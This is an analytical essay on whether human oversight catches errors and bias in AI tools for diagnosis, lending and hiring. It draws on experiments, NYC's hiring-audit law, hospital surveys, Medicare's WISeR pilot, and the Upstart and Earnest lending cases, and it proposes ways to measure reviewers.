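*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 trial in Pakistan, found that training did not stop wrong AI advice from misleading physicians. All 44 physicians had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could choose to consult advice from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. That group scored 73.3 percent and the others scored 84.9 percent. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points. If the planted errors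 affected only the three cases that contained them, the loss in those cases was about 28 percentage points.

A direct warning about bias may work better than a picture of the model's reasoning. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) asked 48 people without legal expertise to decide parole cases alone, with AI recommendations, and with recommendations plus a chart of the tool's supposed ethnic bias. With the chart, participants showed less bias by sex and ethnicity than they did alone. However, the researchers had balanced the recommendations across groups and generated the bias figures at random. The experiment therefore suggests that a warning makes people more careful about fairness, but it could not test whether they can find and correct a real bias.

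### Information and authority

Some errors never reach the person who is supposed to correct them. The example sepsis alert missed 35 of 100 Black patients with sepsis. A nurse can dismiss a false alarm, but a missed patient triggers no alarm, so she has nothing to review. Similarly, a loan officer who sees only the applications that a tool refuses can't catch its bad approvals.

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran an experiment in which the overseers had a warning and complete freedom to decide. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each professional chose one applicant for a job or a loan from each of 12 pairs. The applicants were real people who had earlier done sums or played a game in which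 they could repay borrowed money. The professionals' pay depended on how an applicant they had chosen had performed.

One third of the professionals received no AI advice. Another third received advice from a "fair" model that did not use gender or nationality, and the rest received advice from a "generic" model that used both and strongly favoured men. The researchers told the last group that relying on the model might lead them to discriminate.

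The professionals followed both models at the same low rate. Even when a model rated one applicant clearly higher, they chose that applicant only about 55 percent of the time. Professionals deciding alone had favoured women. With the fair model this preference disappeared, and with the generic model it became a preference for men, so a tool's bias can influence people even when they often reject its advice.

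Overseers also have less authority at work than in an experiment. Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed 13 of the participants, who saw their role as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge company guidelines. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override a tool, and feedback on whether their decisions had turned out well. A lender can easily provide the guidance, but it can't provide full feedback because it never learns how most rejected applicants would have done.

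### The overseer's own bias

Gaudeul and colleagues also asked the professionals which applicants they preferred. Germans tended to prefer Germans, and Italians preferred Italians. These preferences influenced their choices about as much with either model as with no model, and the fair model did not reduce bias by nationality. Even if a lender removes a bias from its scorecard, its staff may therefore still introduce bias when they make decisions.

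Even people who show no bias on their own can pick it up from a tool. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, had 528 members of the US public screen résumés. In each round they had four minutes to choose three of five candidates. Two qualified candidates were White, two were from one other racial group, and the fifth was unqualified. The researchers had matched the four qualified résumés for quality, so race gave no reason to prefer one of them. The results for well-paid jobs were:

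| Simulated AI advice | Share of AI recommendations favouring White candidates | Participants' probability of choosing mostly White candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderately favours White candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Recommends only White candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderately favours the other group | 26% | 25% |
| Recommends only the other group | 0% | 9% |

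Participants copied a moderate bias almost exactly and resisted an extreme one only slightly. Hiring experience made no detectable difference, and even some participants who considered the advice poor were swayed by it. But the participants were choosing in a hurry among equally good candidates, with nothing at stake, so following the tool was an easy way to break a tie. The professionals in the European experiment had money at stake and followed the advice much less.

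### Green's argument against oversight requirements

Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by a machine, fourteen stressed human discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human involvement without defining it precisely. The argument goes like this:

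1. Most research finds that people cannot reliably judge when an algorithm is wrong, and their overrides often make decisions worse.
2. Policymakers nevertheless treat human oversight as a reason to allow tools they would otherwise consider too flawed to use.
3. Oversight requirements therefore reduce scrutiny of flawed tools without reliably reducing the harm.
4. When harm occurs, the blame falls on front-line staff, although managers and vendors chose the tool.

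One of Green's examples is a Wisconsin case about COMPAS, a score that estimates the risk of reoffending. The state's Supreme Court worried about errors and bias but allowed judges to consider the score in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. The court upheld the defendant's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green objects that the score is useless if it cannot change a sentence, and still needs to be accurate and fair if it can.

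Green's example of misplaced blame comes from Detroit, where police arrested the wrong man after a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed the investigators, although by his own account the system was wrong 96 percent of the time. A bank could similarly defend a biased scorecard by saying that loan officers make the final decisions.

Green, who does not want to replace people with machines, would require an agency to justify its use of a tool in writing, with evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would have to approve the plan before the agency could use the tool.

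The first premise is too pessimistic for some settings. Green acknowledges that child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of a risk tool's errors. They may have been able to do so because they had information about the families that the tool lacked. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on courts, cites a 2025 study in which some judges outperformed the algorithm's recommendations. A case study of lending by HIIG, a German research institute, found that human judgement matters most in ambiguous cases. For example, a loan officer might learn that an applicant's missed payments came from a bank error that the credit file does not show.

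Physicians in Chanda and colleagues' experiment also benefited on balance. The AI's advice led them to correct 110 wrong answers and abandon 23 right ones. They had to give their own answer before seeing the AI's. Green considers this design promising, but the experiment did not compare it with showing the advice first.

People can make better decisions with a tool than without it and still do no better than the tool alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), a review of many experiments, found that people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which physicians diagnosed patients more accurately with AI's help but did not clearly outperform the AI alone. As tools improve, the case for human review will depend more on the reviewer having knowledge that the tool lacks.

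These examples don't refute the rest of Green's argument. They show that oversight can work in particular places, but a general requirement relies on it working everywhere. An organisation that wants credit for human review should have to show that its own reviewers catch errors.

### From the laboratory to the workplace

Laboratory tasks can make people look worse at oversight than they are. A doctor reading a written case cannot examine the patient or ask a colleague, and a participant choosing between invented applicants cannot phone a former employer. Some professionals in the European experiment also questioned the choice of applicant traits and the format of the advice.

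Laboratory tasks can also make people look better at handling faulty advice than they would be in practice. In Jabbour's experiment and the trial in Pakistan, half of the advice given to some participants was faulty. The more realistic tool tested in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) got only 120 of 5,264 predictions wrong, or about one in 44. People who see errors that rarely may stop looking for them. Medical experts in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) made larger errors under time pressure, although they gave up a correct judgement for wrong AI advice in about 7 percent of their assessments with or without it.

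Many medical experiments measure only overall accuracy, so they cannot show whether oversight protects one group of patients less than another. In hiring, where fairness gets more attention, Kaya and Bogers (2026) still found few studies comparing the fairness of decisions by people, by AI and by both together. Researchers can rarely check real decisions by race. They could at the hospital in Obermeyer and colleagues' study, where doctors did little to correct the score.

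### Measuring oversight

An organisation can test its reviewers by planting errors in the tool's recommendations. For example, a lender could take 1,000 old applications on which experts agree about the right decision and alter the tool's recommendation in 200 of them. Loan officers would then review all 1,000 without knowing which recommendations are wrong.

| | Group A | Group B | Both groups |
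|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations corrected | 70 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 60% |
| Right recommendations overturned | 20 of 400 | 40 of 400 | 7.5% |
| Median time per case | 4 minutes | 3 minutes | 3.5 minutes |

The officers reduce the number of wrong decisions from 200 to 140, because they correct 120 errors and add 60. But the result depends on how often the tool is wrong:

errors corrected = tool's error rate × share of wrong advice corrected

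errors added = (1 − tool's error rate) × share of right advice overturned

If the tool is wrong in only 5 percent of real cases, the same officers will correct 30 errors per 1,000 applications and introduce about 71 new ones. Their review reduces the total number of errors only if the tool is wrong in more than 11 percent of cases. A lender that reports only that its officers caught 60 percent of the tool's errors would hide the errors they introduced.

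The officers catch 20 percentage points fewer errors in group B, plus or minus about 13, and spend less time on each of its cases. Very short times suggest that officers are approving recommendations without reading the file, although long times do not prove careful thought.

The denominator also matters, because wrong advice looks less harmful when the total includes decisions where it could not have misled anyone. In Chanda and colleagues' experiment, physicians gave up a right answer for the AI's wrong one in 17 of 736 decisions, or 2 percent. This could happen only in the 48 cases where the physician was right and the AI was wrong, and the rate among those was 35 percent. In the lung pathology trial, wrong advice led to harmful changes in 0.2 percent of all readings but in 10 percent of those where the advice was wrong.

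Signal detection theory, a method from psychology, separates an officer's ability to spot errors from her willingness to overrule the tool:

ability = z(share of wrong advice corrected) − z(share of right advice overturned)

reluctance = −½ × [z(share of wrong advice corrected) + z(share of right advice overturned)]

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, so 50 percent becomes 0 and 70 percent becomes 0.52. The officers' ability to recognise errors is 2.17 for group A and 1.28 for group B, while their reluctance to overrule the tool is similar, at 0.56 and 0.64. Encouraging them to overrule it more often would therefore not make them better at recognising errors in group B. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) found that AI recommendations shifted people's threshold for a decision without making them better at telling right answers from wrong ones. People who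 knew more about the task were better at it, but their thresholds shifted just as much.

Hospitals should plant errors in old cases, because a false recommendation in a current case could hurt a patient. Planted errors don't reveal a bias that is small in each case but adds up over thousands. To detect that, the organisation has to compare the tool's recommendations with the final decisions for each group and check whether human review narrowed the gap between groups.

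### The draft standards on human oversight

Two standards on human oversight were still in development in July 2026, according to Portail Qualité. ISO/IEC 42105 offers guidance on how people control and monitor AI systems. ETUC reported that it was in its final ballot in February. The European draft, prEN 18229, is meant to support the AI Act and contains requirements as well as guidance. In February its first part covered logging, transparency and human oversight, but by July oversight had its own part, prEN 18229-3.

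The published summaries of both drafts are only a sentence or two long and do not mention planted errors, correction rates or results by group, though the full texts may. ISO/IEC 42105 is guidance and so is unlikely to require anyone to reach a particular result, which makes the European draft the better place for a test.

While the EU was still negotiating the AI Act, Walter (2023) proposed that human oversight be tested, and not relied on if it fails to prevent harm or makes it worse. The European standard could apply this rule by letting a provider count human review as a safeguard only if it reports how many planted errors reviewers caught, how many correct recommendations they overturned, and how both figures differed between groups. The provider would need to run the test with its customers' staff, because a bank's loan officers may have less time, information or authority than the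 people who tested the tool for its developer.

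## What happens when testing is required, and when it is left to choice

New York City has required employers to publish numerical bias audits of some hiring tools since July 2023. Although the law covers hiring rather than finance or health care, it is one of the few that require organisations to publish such figures, and researchers have studied it closely. Its results suggest what a similar requirement might achieve for lenders and hospitals.

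### What New York's auditors calculate

New York City's Local Law 144, passed in 2021, lets an employer use an "automated employment decision tool" only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the tool.

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) describes the calculation. For a tool that picks candidates to advance, the auditor calculates each group's selection rate. For a tool that scores candidates, the auditor instead uses the share of each group that scores above the median of the whole sample. The auditor repeats this for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. The law does not require figures for age or disability.

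It also sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool. A rejected candidate might, however, use that figure in a discrimination claim.

The median is a poor place to measure bias because the result can miss differences among the highest scorers. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The published ratio is 1.0. But if 16 of the 20 highest scorers are men and the employer interviews only those 20, the ratio for getting an interview is 0.25. Before the law took effect, Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) made a similar objection in *Local Law 144*. They argued that the measure ignores most of the distribution of scores and so cannot reliably detect bias. They worked for Holistic AI, which later produced a fifth of the audit reports that Gerchick and colleagues found and still had to report the measure its own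 researchers had criticized.

### What researchers found when they looked

The city keeps no public list of audits, so researchers had to search employers' websites. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 of the required notices. Consumer Reports' *New Research* describes a count of 267 employers that found 14 reports and 12 notices.

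Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours on a longer search. By early November 2024 they had found 44 reports containing 116 audits, including audits for about 2 percent of the Fortune 500. They probably missed some, because employers put the reports in odd places and sometimes replaced an old report with a new one at the same address. Of the 25 reports they found for 2023, only 13 were followed by a report for 2024.

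In 53 percent of the audits, at least one ratio was below 0.8, the threshold in the four-fifths rule. *Null Compliance* had found that 96 percent of the individual ratios were above 0.8. The two findings may be consistent, because an audit contains many ratios. If an audit has 20, and each has an independent 4 percent chance of falling below 0.8, the chance of at least one low ratio is 56 percent. All the low ratios in the later study involved race, alone or combined with sex.

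Employers may also be more likely to publish audits with favorable results. Publishing a low ratio gives claimants evidence against the employer, so researchers quoted by Consumer Reports suspect that lawyers sometimes advise clients to break the law by not publishing. Fines start at no more than $500 and rise to $1,500 for later violations, much less than a lawsuit would cost a large company.

Many of the figures are unreliable even where employers did publish. In 83 percent of the audits, the auditor lacked the race or sex of some candidates, and a few audits lacked it for most of them. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far the missing candidates could change each group's selection rate:

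lowest rate = selected ÷ (known applicants + missing applicants)

highest rate = (selected + missing applicants) ÷ (known applicants + missing applicants)

Suppose an employer selected 50 of 100 applicants known to be Black, the most selected group also has a rate of 50 percent, and another 100 applicants did not state their race. The published ratio of the two rates is 1.0. If all 100 were Black, their group's true rate could be from 25 to 75 percent, depending on how many of them were selected, and the ratio could be from 0.5 to 1.5. Under this extreme assumption, 70 percent of the ratios the researchers could check this way might have been below 0.8. When they assumed instead that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the others, the figure fell to 28 percent. The second assumption is more plausible, though people who expect discrimination may be less willing to state their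 race.

Some audits used hardly any real data. The law permits "test data" when an employer has too few real candidates, and 16 percent of the reports relied on it. In one case the auditor generated candidates' scores at random, so the audit could reveal nothing about the tool. The law also lets auditors pool data from several employers. JetBlue, Pfizer and two other companies posted reports on the same vendor's tools that seem to share some of the same underlying analyses. Candidates usually can't tell how much of such a report concerns the company they applied to.

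Auditors calculate the simple ratio by dividing each group's rate by the highest rate, so no group's ratio should exceed 1. Yet more than half of the audits contained a ratio above 1, generally because auditors disagreed about which groups could be the comparison group.

### How employers decide that the law does not apply

The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. Under the city's narrow interpretation, a tool counts only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it override conclusions from other factors, including a person's judgement. So a recruiter who looks at both the score and the résumé, and maintains that neither is decisive, can conclude that no audit is necessary.

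The employer decides for itself whether its tool is exempt and does not have to report that decision. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) calls this "unfettered discretion". This discretion makes the law very hard to study, since an outsider who finds no audit cannot know whether the employer is breaking the law, has no such tool, or has decided that its tool is exempt. The title *Null Compliance* refers to this situation.

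According to PYMNTS's *Cornell University Finds Few Companies Disclosing AI Influence on Hiring*, the original proposal would have covered most automated hiring tools. The narrower wording assumes that people who can disagree with a tool will do so. In the résumé experiment by Wilson and colleagues, people could disagree with the tool, but when it was moderately biased, they copied its bias almost exactly. A lending law with the same wording would probably exempt many banks whose loan officers rarely depart from the score.

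*City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (Columbia News Service, 2024) reports that some employers responded to the law by giving up the tools. Whether candidates gained depends on how fairly those companies' recruiters choose without a tool, and nobody has to audit those choices.

### What the State Comptroller found

Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action when they published. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reported on the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, the city agency responsible for enforcement. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the handling of complaints and the accuracy of the department's reviews.

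The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff also reviewed 32 companies and found 17 potential cases that the department had missed, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The staff faced the same uncertainty about which tools the law covers, so some of the 17 may not be violations. Even so, the difference between one and 17 is too large to be explained by a few borderline cases.

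The department relied mainly on complaints and had received only two in about two years, probably because job candidates, like patients, seldom know that a tool scored them. When the Comptroller's staff tested the city's helpline, operators sent most of their calls to the wrong place.

Timko and Schmidt write in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department has agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations. Their firm conducts these audits and would benefit from stricter enforcement, but the department's promise is easy to check.

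### Hospitals that choose whether to test

US hospitals have no comparable duty to publish a bias test, and most of what is known about their testing comes from surveys. *Current Use And Evaluation Of Artificial Intelligence And Predictive Models In US Hospitals* (Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues, 2025) analysed answers that 2,425 hospitals gave to the American Hospital Association in 2023. About 65 percent used predictive models. Of those that did, 61 percent had checked models for accuracy on data from their own health system, and 44 percent had checked them for bias.

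ONC's *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI* (2025) gives higher figures for 2024. It found that 71 percent of hospitals used predictive AI. Of those, 82 percent reported evaluating it for accuracy, 74 percent for bias, and 79 percent reported evaluating it after they had begun using it. The rise from 44 to 74 percent may not reflect one year's progress, because the total depends heavily on whether it includes hospitals that tested only some of their models.

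Both surveys also rely on one person's account of each hospital's practices. That person could report that the hospital checks for bias after reading a vendor's brochure on fairness, or after comparing the share of sepsis cases an alert caught in each racial group. The surveys did not collect the results of these checks, so they can't show how many hospitals found a bias or acted on it. They probably overstate how much checking hospitals do, because few managers like to report that they have checked nothing.

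Nong and colleagues found that hospitals with higher operating margins, and those that built their own models, were more likely to test locally. Poorer hospitals buy finished products and have fewer people to evaluate them, so their patients depend most on testing done by others. The shortage of expertise seems widespread. Olsen (2026) reports in *HHS details takeaways from sweeping AI request for information* that when HHS asked for views on AI, the sector wanted federal help with evaluating tools, among other things.

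### What device makers disclose

Buyers of AI medical devices can read the summaries that the FDA publishes when it authorises a product. Two reviews counted how often those summaries mention particular groups of patients.

*A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices* (Muralidharan and colleagues, 2024) covers the summaries for 692 devices authorised between 1995 and 2023. Only 3.6 percent of the summaries gave the race or ethnicity of the people in the manufacturer's study, and more than 80 percent did not give their ages. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker and colleagues, 2025) covers 903 devices and identifies a clinical performance study for 505 of them. Of those 505, 29 percent had data by sex and 23 percent addressed age groups.

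The two reviews counted different things. A summary can describe who took part in a study without reporting how well the device worked for each group, which is harder to do. So the 3.6 percent figure, if anything, overstates how often a buyer could look up a device's performance by race.

A manufacturer may have done the test even if the figure is missing, because manufacturers send the FDA far more than the agency publishes. Many of these devices also predate the FDA's January 2025 draft guidance, which recommends subgroup results. Still, a hospital choosing between two products can use only the information available to it, and it will soon have less because the federal label for predictive tools in health-record software ends on 28 December 2026.

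### Medicare's experiment with AI reviews

On 1 January 2026 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs Medicare, began a pilot called WISeR in six states. To be assured that Medicare will pay for any of 13 kinds of service, such as steroid injections in the spine, doctors there must get approval in advance. Six private companies review the requests using AI. CMS requires a qualified clinician to review every refusal.

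Much of what the public knows about the pilot comes from internal CMS records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, obtained through a lawsuit. EFF released about 1,000 pages in September 2026. Cohen and Guariglia (2026), in *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare's AI Experiment*, announced more than 800 further pages on 27 October.

The most striking figures predate both releases. EFF's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violation of the Freedom of Information Act* (2026), filed in March, cites a Washington Post report in which officials said that 62 percent of requests in Texas were approved at first and 84 percent after human review. If both figures are shares of all requests, the first stage failed to approve 38 of every 100, and reviewers then approved 22 of those 38, or 58 percent. Nonalgorithmic treats this as evidence of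 how often people reversed the machine's decisions.

That reading is plausible, but the figures do not show whether the tool or the reviewers were right. The tool may have been too strict, the reviewers may have been too lenient, or the doctors may have sent in missing paperwork between the two stages. Finding out would require independent clinicians to review a sample of the files without knowing either decision.

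The released records are better evidence about how CMS supervised its contractors. Between January and March it sent demands to four of the six, which Hanson (2026) describes in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*:

| Contractor | State | What CMS raised |
|---|---|---|
| Genzeon | New Jersey | 459 cases awaiting a decision letter, some for as long as 23 days |
| Zyter | Arizona | No decision letters sent to doctors or patients |
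| Virtix Health | Washington | Blank or incomplete letters, and "denial patterns that raise questions" |
| Innovaccer | Ohio | An online portal that still did not work after an extended deadline |

CMS threatened to withhold payments from Innovaccer. It also required a corrective action plan from Virtix for missing the 72-hour limit on decisions. Parker Poe's *CMS Enforcement Action Heightens Scrutiny of AI-Assisted Medicare Reviews* (2026) notes that this finding did not concern the accuracy of Virtix's AI. Genzeon took responsibility for its backlog and said it had fixed most of the causes. Zyter blamed a late and hurried start.

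Some of the early results cannot be evidence about AI. About a month before launch, Innovaccer warned CMS that its software was unfinished and that it would automatically approve every request until the software was ready. An analyst who found equal approval rates for Black and White patients in Ohio during such a period would have learned nothing about the tool, because every request would have been approved.

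The reversal rate, the delays and the demands to vendors all describe patients as a whole, so none of these figures measures bias between groups. EFF asked for any tests of accuracy or bias, but its list of the records released so far contains no bias test. CMS is still releasing documents, so one may appear later.

CMS could run such a test fairly easily. Two contractors alone refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and Medicare already records its patients' age, sex and race, though race less accurately. An analyst could compare how often the tool did not recommend approval for each group, how often clinicians then approved those requests, and how long patients waited.

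The comparison would be worth making because the contractors have a financial reason to refuse coverage. They receive up to 20 percent of the savings when Medicare does not pay, which could be $2,000 on a $10,000 procedure, but nothing if the patient overturns the refusal on appeal. According to EFF, poor quality scores reduce a contractor's payments by only 5 to 10 percent, or $100 to $200 of that $2,000. If some groups of patients appeal less often, refusing them is more profitable, even if nobody intends to treat them differently.

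### Upstart and the price of a fairer model

Two lending cases show what happens when outsiders examine a lender's model. The first involved Upstart, an online lending platform whose model considers applicants' education and jobs as well as their credit records. It began in 2020, when the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, ran a paired-input test by requesting quotes for applicants who were identical except for their university. On a five-year, $30,000 loan, a graduate of Howard, a historically Black university, would have paid about $3,500 more than a graduate of New York University.

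A comparison of a few universities cannot show how a model treats Black borrowers in general. But this one drew attention, and Upstart agreed with the group and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund to let Relman Colfax, a civil-rights law firm, monitor its lending. The firm published four reports between 2021 and 2024.

The monitor had access to Upstart's model and data, which outside researchers almost never get. It found a gap in approvals between Black and White applicants and considered it large enough to justify a search for less discriminatory alternatives. The search produced a model with a smaller gap and somewhat lower accuracy. The monitor and Upstart disagreed about whether that model was a real alternative and, according to the final report, never resolved the question.

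Relman Colfax and Upstart disagreed about how much accuracy a lender should have to give up to use an alternative model. Relman Colfax suggested looking at the range of statistical uncertainty around the original model's accuracy. If the alternative's accuracy falls within that range, the lender cannot be confident that the original is better. Upstart did not accept this as the test of its business needs.

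Suppose, for example, that the original model has an AUC of 0.750, give or take 0.004. An alternative at 0.747 would qualify. But a lender with a hundredth of the records would have a margin ten times as wide, so a model at 0.715 would qualify too, although it is probably much worse. The rule is therefore most demanding for lenders with the least evidence about their models. It is also lenient toward alternatives because both models score the same applicants. Much of the luck in the sample affects them equally, so the difference between them is more certain than either figure alone.

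A lender could object that a loss too small to detect in a test can still cost millions over a large portfolio, and the monitor could answer that the lender has no good evidence of such a loss. A fixed allowance, such as one extra default per 1,000 loans, would settle more such disputes than a rule based on uncertainty, but someone with authority would have to choose the number. The monitor lacked that authority, and Upstart was free to refuse.

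### Earnest and the tests that were missing

In July 2025, Massachusetts Attorney General Andrea Campbell announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student-loan company. Her office alleged that Earnest had not tested its models for disparate impact. It also alleged that Earnest scored people refinancing student loans partly on the average default rate of the college they had attended, so an applicant with a spotless record could lose points because others from her college had not repaid. The office alleged that this disproportionately harmed Black and Hispanic applicants. It also objected to a rule that automatically rejected applicants who were not citizens or permanent residents.

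Earnest had to stop using the college default rate, set up a system for governing and testing its models, and report to the Attorney General on its compliance. Because the case ended in a settlement, no court examined the evidence, and other lenders did not learn how large a disparity would have been acceptable. But the case showed that a state may treat a failure to test as a fault in itself, even though the CFPB has since dropped disparate-impact claims from its own rules.

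The Upstart and Earnest cases give a lender's lawyers reasons both for and against testing. Upstart submitted to tests, and a published report described a gap it had not closed. Earnest, which according to the state did not test, paid $2.5 million. Regulation B keeps certain voluntary self-tests confidential if the lender corrects what it finds, but it covers only tests that generate new information, such as sending in trained testers. An analysis of existing loan records, the most common bias test, is not protected, which makes it one of the riskier tests for a lender to put in writing.

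### Access, independence and incentives

Auditors, regulators and researchers each lack something that another has:

| Who tests | Access | Independence | Incentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor whom the audited firm pays | Whatever the client provides | Weak, since the client can hire someone else next year | To keep the client |
| Regulator or state attorney general | Can demand records by law | The firm does not pay, but political priorities can change | To win clear cases and meet public expectations |
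| Outside researcher | Usually only public documents or the tool's answers | Strong, unless access depends on the firm's goodwill | To publish something new, which favours striking results |
| Monitor under an agreement | The model and data, within agreed terms | Fairly strong if critics help to choose the monitor | To keep the trust of both sides |

New York's law requires an independent auditor but lets the employer choose and pay the auditor. One audit firm gave tools a "pass" even when it lacked demographic data on the vast majority of candidates. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that firm had failed a tool, but outsiders cannot tell whether this is because the firm is lenient or because its clients do not publish failures.

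*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) explains that the rules leave auditors to decide how to get access to a tool and what evidence to collect. An auditor who asks for more than a spreadsheet of results may lose the job to one who doesn't. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025), Galdon Clavell and González Sendino of the audit firm Eticas list data requirements, data reliability and the choice of measures among the problems they faced.

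Auditors' methods can be as hard to inspect as the tools they test. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026) contains a catalogue of risks and one complete example, on leaks of personal data, which includes the thresholds that turn a measurement into a grade. Eticas keeps most of its other thresholds private, an ordinary commercial choice, so a lender with a good grade from Eticas and a poor one from a competitor could not easily find out why the grades differ.

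*A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) proposes that auditors work to criteria fixed in advance, as financial auditors do, and applies the idea to New York's law. Its criteria also cover how the employer governs the tool and assesses its risks. Public criteria would make it harder for an auditor to relax the standards for a client. Auditors would still depend on their clients for payment, but a regulator could reduce that problem by assigning auditors and paying them from a fee on all the firms it covers.

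Regulators have the best access to data, but they look for the problems their rules cover. CMS had every contractor's records and used them to enforce deadlines. Outside researchers tend to ask questions that nobody else is responsible for, as Obermeyer and colleagues did, but they seldom get the data they need. A standard that relied on researchers to find faults regulators don't look for would have to give them a right of access to the data, while protecting patients' and borrowers' privacy.

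### Bad measures and weak enforcement

New York's law has two problems that need different fixes. The median rule would have hidden the fact that 16 of the 20 interviews went to men, even if every employer in the city had complied perfectly. Most employers could also publish nothing and face no penalty, and a perfect measure would not have changed that. Hiring more inspectors would fix only the second problem, and would produce many more audits that rely on the flawed median rule.

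The same distinction helps with the other cases:

| Case | The measure | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| New York's hiring law | Specified, but weak for scored candidates and missing data | Weak |
| Hospitals' own checks | Each hospital's choice | None for a particular test |
| WISeR | Clear for deadlines, with no sign yet of one for group differences | Active on deadlines |
| Upstart | Detailed, with a dispute over acceptable accuracy | None, because the monitor could only recommend |
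| Earnest | No public limit on disparity | A payment and binding duties |

WISeR is encouraging in one respect because CMS set and enforced a 72-hour limit that anyone could check. CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* warned contractors that the agency would take corrective action if they missed the limit, and when one did, CMS acted within months. A similarly plain requirement to report refusals and reversals by group would give CMS staff something to enforce.

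Extending a version of New York's law to lenders could fix both faults at modest cost. Every lender above a certain size would file a return with the regulator each year, and a lender that considered its tool exempt would have to explain why. The others would report approval rates for their own applicants at the cut-off they actually use, with a range to show the uncertainty from missing or estimated data on race. The regulator would publish the returns in one place and recalculate a random sample from the lenders' raw records. Lenders would still argue about how large a gap is acceptable, but they could no longer avoid the question by withholding their results.
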